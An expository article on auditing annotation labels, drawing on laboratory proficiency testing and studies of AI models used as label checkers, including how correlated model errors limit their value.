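Peers' averages are often accurate. In *Determining Moisture Content in Milk Powder* (2025), the average of the participating laboratories differed from an independent reference value by 0.07 grams of water per 100 grams of powder, less than one might expect between repeat measurements by the same laboratory. A scheme with results like these could reasonably rely on the peers' average most of the time, but its organisers needed the reference value to know that the average was accurate.

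For some measurements, no reference method exists. *Longitudinal evaluation of manufacturer-specific differences for high-sensitive CRP EQA results* (2024) covers one such case, a marker of inflammation. The scheme's organiser had to judge each laboratory against the average for laboratories using the same manufacturer's test, so a laboratory could pass by agreeing with that group even if all of them were wrong. Comparing the manufacturers' averages is still useful, because two that differ cannot both be right. In annotation, a second pool of annotators with different training allows a similar comparison when nobody can supply the correct answers.

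### What outside checks cost

The best proficiency tests use patient-like samples, reference values and repeated measurements. Miller and colleagues say these tests are rare, partly because the samples and reference measurements are expensive. In the creatinine study, the organisers had to find suitable blood donors and send fresh serum to nearly 500 laboratories within 50 hours of donation. They therefore used fresh serum only occasionally, alongside the processed samples in their regular surveys.

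An annotation project can divide its budget in the same way, between routine checks by the team and occasional checks by an outsider. If the entomologist needs two minutes per photograph, checking 29 photographs takes about an hour, 385 take about 13 hours, and all 933 unanimous photographs take about 31 hours. In research mathematics, if each problem takes a specialist a full day, a sample of 29 takes almost six working weeks.

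A small outside check can still be more useful than more internal work. Adding two annotators to the wasp project would require 2,000 more labels and leave about 100 photographs wrong. The entomologist could spend a little over two hours checking 64 photographs on which the annotators all agreed, with a 95% chance of finding a mislabelled velvet ant. She could then add an explanation of the mistake to the guidelines, and the existing annotators could search for similar photographs. The project would need her only briefly because much of her knowledge is easy to pass on.

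This doesn't work for every subject. In the meme project, the annotators kept overlooking some persuasion techniques even after weeks of feedback. A lead should expect to repeat the checks when an expert's advantage comes from practice rather than from knowing a few facts.

The lead also has to choose an outsider without knowing what the team doesn't know. A beetle specialist might be as unaware as the annotators that velvet ants are wasps. It may therefore be worth showing a small random sample to two people from different fields before paying one of them for a full audit.

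### References with ceilings of their own

An outside audit seems only to replace one ceiling with a higher one, because every reference depends on people, instruments or earlier measurements that can be wrong. The entomologist has gaps in her knowledge, and so does anyone who might check her work.

A check can be useful even if it is less accurate than the annotators, as long as it makes mistakes on different items. An audit still can't prove that a dataset has no errors left.

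Suppose a beekeeper labels all the hornet moths and velvet ants correctly but is wrong about 20% of the other photographs. Her overall accuracy is 82%, compared with 88.7% for each annotator. She disagrees with the team's majority label on about 280 photographs, and the team is wrong on roughly 100 of those. Her labels would be a poor replacement for the team's, but a reviewer who checks only the disagreements has about 280 photographs to look at instead of 1,000, and these include nearly all the team's errors.

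Someone still has to settle those 280 cases, and letting the beekeeper decide them would introduce about 180 new errors. The annotators can check her explanations rather than trust her, and checking a fact is usually much easier than realising that one doesn't know it. If she explains that some female wasps have no wings, they can look this up and compare their photographs with a field guide.

The value of an additional check depends on how much its errors overlap with those of earlier checks. If two checks each miss 30% of wrong labels, together they could miss anywhere from none to 30%. They miss 9% if their failures are independent.

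A lead can't measure this overlap without knowing the right answers, but can often predict it from how each check works. For example, routine testosterone tests usually use antibodies, which may also react with similar hormones. The reference method separates the substances in the sample and identifies testosterone by the mass of its molecules. A hormone that causes an error in the antibody test is therefore unlikely to cause the same error in the reference method.

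## AI models as checkers of human labels

An AI model costs far less per item than an entomologist, and it was trained on more text and pictures than any annotator has seen. It may therefore supply knowledge that everyone in the pool lacks. Its value as an outside check depends on how much its mistakes overlap with those of the annotators.

### Flagging labels that the models reject

The usual method has three steps:

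1. Several models label the items without seeing the existing labels.
2. A program finds the items on which the models agree with one another but not with the recorded label.
3. People look at those items and decide whether the label or the models are wrong.

Checking labels with AI models can catch errors on which every annotator agreed, which a review of disputed items would miss. Three models that recognised velvet ants would reject the label "other insects" no matter how many people had chosen it.

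In *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026), Degtiarev, Gromova and colleagues applied the method to MMStar, a set of 1,500 four-option questions about images. They compared the recorded answers with those of three models. On 134 questions (8.9%), all the model answers that their software could read agreed with each other but differed from the recorded answer. On 17 of these questions, the software could read only two of the three model answers.

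An earlier version of the software mistakenly copied the recorded labels into the models' answers. This hid all but 12 of the 134 conflicts, because a copied answer always matches the label.

Degtiarev and colleagues call the 134 questions "candidates" for label errors and leave the decision to human reviewers. Their data support this caution. When two of the models were both wrong according to the recorded answers, they chose the same wrong option in 64% to 74% of cases. The figure fell to 26% or 27% when the researchers shuffled the answers so that the models were no longer responding to the same question.

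If three models were all wrong and chose at random among three wrong options, they would all pick the same one about 11% of the time (1/3 × 1/3). If instead each pair picked the same wrong option 70% of the time, all three would do so at least 40% of the time. Agreement among such models is therefore much weaker evidence against a label than agreement among three independent opinions.

The 64% to 74% figure may exaggerate the problem, though, because a model counts as wrong whenever its answer differs from the recorded one. If the recorded answer is wrong and two models both give the correct answer, they appear to share a mistake.

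The value of a flag also depends on how many labels are wrong. Suppose three models unanimously reject 80% of the wrong labels in a dataset, and 3.3% of the right ones because of mistakes they share.

| | Wasp project | A project with better labels |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels among 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| Wrong labels that the models reject | 80 | 8 |
| Right labels that the models reject | 30 | 33 |
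| Share of flagged labels that are wrong | 73% | 20% |

The same models behave the same way in both projects, but their flags are mostly right in one and mostly wrong in the other. A project lead who automatically replaced every flagged label would improve the wasp dataset and damage the other, which had better labels to begin with.

### Mistakes that models share

Language models tend to make the same mistakes even when different companies build them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared how hundreds of models answered two large sets of multiple-choice questions.

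| | 71 models, 14,042 questions | 349 models, 12,032 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Two wrong models choose the same answer | 60% | 42% |
| Expected if they chose among wrong answers at random | 33% | 13% |

Models from the same company made more similar errors. But accurate models tended to share errors even when their developers and designs differed, so a lead cannot get independent opinions simply by choosing the best model from each of three companies.

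Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, likewise found that models' mistakes became more similar as the models became more capable. They also had models judge other models' answers without an answer key. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, accepted 71% of the answers from a smaller model in its own family and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although on multiple-choice versions of the questions the smaller model was right 41% of the time and Llama 51%. Across all the judges, models whose mistakes resembled the judge's received higher scores, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy.

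A model that checks labels could show the same favouritism. If some annotators used a chatbot for help, a checker that makes similar errors would probably accept the chatbot's mistakes.

Label errors might explain some of this similarity, as they might on MMStar. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) tested this for rough numerical estimates. It flagged 5.5% of the items as possible answer-key errors, and removing those items changed the models' average error per item by only 5.3%. The models shared real mistakes on this task, though the proportion of real mistakes may differ on other datasets.

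Adding models may not solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of the questions, but the best single model was right on 90.5%. On 98.4% of the questions, at least one model was right.

The last figure shows a weakness in requiring unanimity. The one model that gets the right answer may be the only one to reject a wrong label, and the rule then discards that rejection. Flagging a label whenever any single model rejects it would catch more errors but would also send people many more false alarms.

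### Whether models repeat the annotators' mistakes

Shared errors among models matter less if they fall on items that the annotators labelled correctly, because the models would then raise false alarms but still catch the annotators' mistakes. It would be more serious if the models and the annotators were wrong about the same items, because the models would then accept the wrong labels they were supposed to flag.

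Some evidence suggests that models identify things that annotators miss. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) compared crowd workers' ratings of summaries with those of language models. Where the two differed, experts sided with the models more often, and the models did better still when their confidence was higher. In *LLMs as Span Annotators* (2025), models marked passages that contained errors or propaganda. The marks that the researchers judged correct overlapped with human annotators' marks by only 24% on a strict measure and 51% on a looser one. The models had evidently found problems that people had not marked, although the people may have overlooked them rather than lacked the knowledge to recognise them. An AI-assisted review also flagged errors in FrontierMath that expert mathematicians had missed.

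The opposing argument is that most of a model's training material comes from people, so a misconception that is common among people will be common in the material too. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) warns that a model trained on medical writing may absorb the rules of thumb that mislead doctors. The risk is greater if a model learns from labels produced by the same pool of annotators whose work it checks.

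Researchers can measure this with ImageNet, the photograph collection whose wildlife labels specialists audited. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used two later projects in which people relabelled ImageNet's 50,000 validation images. According to ReImageNet, the project he treats as the main reference, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. He then ran 66 image classifiers trained on ImageNet's own training labels.

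All 66 classifiers rejected the recorded label on 1,892 images. Of those with a clear reference answer, 61% were mislabelled, so a label that every classifier rejects is much more likely than average to be wrong. Another 26% had correct labels but showed several labelled objects, and the classifiers may have predicted a different one.

But these images contain only about a fifth of all the wrong labels. On every other mislabelled image, at least one classifier gave the recorded label, although ReImageNet's annotators had not found that object in the picture. A typical classifier repeated the wrong label on about 47% of the mislabelled images. With 1,000 classes to choose from, it would almost never do so by chance.

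This is the clearest sign in these studies that models can repeat a pool's errors, but it has two weaknesses. The other relabelling project accepted the original label on 44% of the images that ReImageNet counts as mislabelled, so some of the "repeated errors" may be defensible answers. The classifiers' errors may also have come from the same resemblances that misled the annotators, rather than from what the classifiers learned from the labels. Classifiers trained to match images with text, rather than on ImageNet's labels, concentrated wrong labels to a similar degree when Guo used them in the same way.

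Few studies compare people and models on the same items, and their results differ by task. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) found that people and language models gave similar answers to everyday reasoning problems, including similar wrong answers. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) asked 136 members of the public and four models to judge whether images of damaged goods and similar evidence were real or AI-generated. By contrast, the people's errors in this study were largely unrelated to the models', while the models' errors were strongly correlated with one another.

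The photograph study also shows that models can make different mistakes from people without being a useful check on them. The models never called a real photograph fake, but they detected an average of only 5.9% of the fakes from one of the best generators. People correctly judged 48.5% of the images from that generator, no better than guessing. Combining the models' and people's answers would not produce reliable labels for these images.

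None of these studies tested a whole annotation team on items beyond its shared ceiling. A team lead could do this with gold items from an outsider. If all three wasp annotators fail 40 photographs of velvet ants and the models label 35 of them correctly, the models can identify velvet ants that the team can't. If the models fail too, their agreement with the team on similar photographs is no evidence that the labels are correct. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* recommends the same kind of comparison for hospitals, because doctors and models can make the same type of mistake, such as fixing on a first impression, but on different patients.

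### The same signal on different items

*VERDICT* (Guan, Dong and colleagues, 2026) shows why it is risky for a lead to assume that a model's flags will be right as often on a new dataset as they were on the last. The paper's system converts drawings of molecules in scientific papers into a text format that computers can search. Four recognition programs read each drawing, and the system accepts a reading if at least two of them identify the same molecule.

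The researchers first tested it on 263 drawings from American Chemical Society (ACS) journals, for which they knew the right answers. They then applied it to open-access articles in PubMed Central (PMC), for which they had no answer key, and a chemist checked 400 of the accepted readings.

| Programs that agreed | Right on ACS drawings | Right on PMC drawings |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly two of four | 71.8% | 95.8% |
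| Three or four | 98.5% | 99.5% |

Readings that three or more programs agreed on were reliable in both collections. Readings that exactly two agreed on were wrong more than a quarter of the time in one collection and less than 5% of the time in the other, PMC. The PMC figures leave out readings that the chemist couldn't score, but counting all nine of those in the two-program group as wrong would lower the group's accuracy only from 95.8% to 91.5%.

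Guan and colleagues don't establish the cause of the difference. The system rejected nearly 80% of the PMC images, compared with 18% of the ACS ones, so it may have kept only the easier drawings. The checks also differed. A computer compared the ACS readings with known structures, while the chemist compared the PMC readings with the pictures and may have missed small errors.

The programs could also agree on something that wasn't a molecule. Under a looser matching rule, the system accepted another 2,193 readings from PMC, and every one was a fragment or contained a placeholder. A rule based on chemistry removed this fault, which more agreement between the same programs would not have exposed.

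Adding a different kind of model, the general-purpose GPT-5.5, helped with the drawings that the four programs left unresolved, but replacing the programs with it would have been a mistake. On the 48 ACS drawings for which no two programs agreed, GPT-5.5 was right 40% of the time, compared with 10% for the system's best guess. Where exactly two programs agreed, their answer was right 72% of the time and GPT-5.5's was right 50% of the time.

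Guo found similar variation when he used two language models that can interpret images, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, to look for wrong labels. He flagged a label if both models rejected it. ImageNet-Hard and ImageNet-A, in the table, are collections of images that earlier models got wrong.

| Images | Flagged labels that were wrong | Wrong labels that the models flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Random ImageNet images | 68% | 47% |
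| ImageNet images that eight classifiers all got wrong | 83% | 66% |
| ImageNet images in ImageNet-Hard | 76% | 40% |
| Images from other sources in ImageNet-Hard | 84% | 65% |
| ImageNet-A | 33% | 7% |

The last two rows use a single human annotator as the reference, so those figures are less certain than the others. Even so, the two models missed 13 of the 14 wrong labels that this person found in the ImageNet-A sample. Correcting the models' count with error rates measured on other images still put the share of wrong labels in ImageNet-A at only 0% to 3%, compared with the annotator's 10%.

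### Labels that the models accept

People usually review only the labels that models reject. *A comprehensive study of LLM-based argument classification* (2025) reviewed all 46 records in one dataset where at least one of two models disagreed with the annotators. Many of the apparent model errors were annotator errors, and in a few cases both were wrong. According to the paper, this doesn't establish that the models are better than their scores, because nobody had checked the records on which the models and annotators agreed. Medical researchers leave the same gap when they retest only disputed specimens.

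Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, checked a sample of agreements. CyberGym is a set of 1,507 tasks in which an AI agent reads about a security flaw and must write an input that crashes the flawed version of a program but not the repaired one. The researchers had a language model examine twice, without seeing its earlier answer, whether each task's description, repair and program versions all concerned the same flaw.

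The two rounds agreed on 1,400 tasks, and experts settled the other 107. Two reviewers then independently examined each of 90 tasks from the 1,400 without seeing the model's label. The researchers kept 88 of the labels and changed two. In both cases, the model had reported a fault that wasn't there. In one, it had overlooked a later repair in the program, and in the other, it had applied the description to a function it didn't cover.

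After weighting for how they chose the sample, Ding and Wu estimate that 0.85% of the agreed labels are wrong, or about 12 tasks. This is encouraging, but the sample gives weaker evidence about faults that both rounds missed. The reviewers found none among 40 tasks that the model had twice passed as sound. With a sample that small, the true rate could be as high as 7.5%, or about 85 of the 1,134 tasks in that group.

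Asking one model twice mostly measures its consistency. Ding and Wu point out that the model can make the same mistake in both rounds, since its instructions were the same each time. *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) gives another reason not to treat consistency as accuracy. After controlling for scores on medical knowledge benchmarks, it found that models with more consistent answers were more prone to a set of known medical mistakes. This finding compares different models, so it doesn't mean that a given model's most consistent answers are its worst.

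### Confirming a model's objection

People who review flagged labels may not know enough to tell whether the label or the objection is right. If the wasp project's lead returns the 110 flagged photographs to the three annotators, they will think that a velvet ant looks like an ant and conclude that the models are wrong. By majority vote, they would probably accept at most one of the 80 correct objections. They would also correctly dismiss nearly all of the 30 mistaken ones. After seeing almost every flag rejected, the lead might stop using the models, although 73% of their objections were correct.

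A fresh reviewer can have a milder form of this problem, as the human annotator in Guo's study did. This volunteer judged whether each image in a batch of 450 matched its label, without seeing any model's answer. For 30 of the images, two relabelling projects had agreed on the correct answer. The volunteer never called a right label wrong, but accepted 4 of the 14 wrong labels they felt able to judge (29%). They marked 28% of the whole batch as unclear.

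Missing knowledge may not explain those four errors. Two involved finely divided classes, which a lack of specialist knowledge should mainly affect, but the other two involved broad ones. Fourteen labels are too few to be sure. The volunteer gave the same answer both times on all 12 repeated images, so asking them again would probably not have corrected much.

A reviewer with this error rate would accept about 57 of the wasp project's 80 correct objections and dismiss the other 23. The lead would lose some of the benefit but would still see that the models were often right.

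How a project asks the question also limits what reviewers can confirm. In ReaL, the other relabelling of ImageNet, people accepted or rejected classes that a set of models had proposed, so they could not choose the right class if no model had proposed it. ReImageNet's annotators instead marked every object they noticed. On 14% of the images, the two projects disagree about whether the original label is right, so even a large human review may not settle an objection to a label.

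If the model gives a reason for its objection, reviewers can sometimes check that reason, as they could with the beekeeper's explanations. They should use a field guide or a museum's website rather than another model, which might make the same mistake.

A model can also give a convincing reason for a false objection, and reviewers may accept it because it sounds expert. The lead can test for this by writing plausible objections to some labels that an outsider has confirmed as correct, and mixing them with the models' objections. Reviewers who accept the invented objections as readily as the others are deferring to the models instead of checking what they are shown.

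Non-experts can confirm some objections. According to the audit, a repair to a program for genetic data in one CyberGym task still let one harmful value through. The researchers made a file containing that value, and it crashed the repaired program. Anyone could see the crash, even though finding the fault required a person or model that understood the code.

Annotators can't test a photograph by running it, as they can with code, and a blurred one may not show the features that a field guide describes. The lead then needs the entomologist, but not for every flag. At two minutes each, she could check a random 20 of the 110 flagged photographs in 40 minutes. If she upheld about 15 of the model's objections and the annotators had dismissed all 20, the lead would know not to rely on the annotators' verdicts for the other 90.
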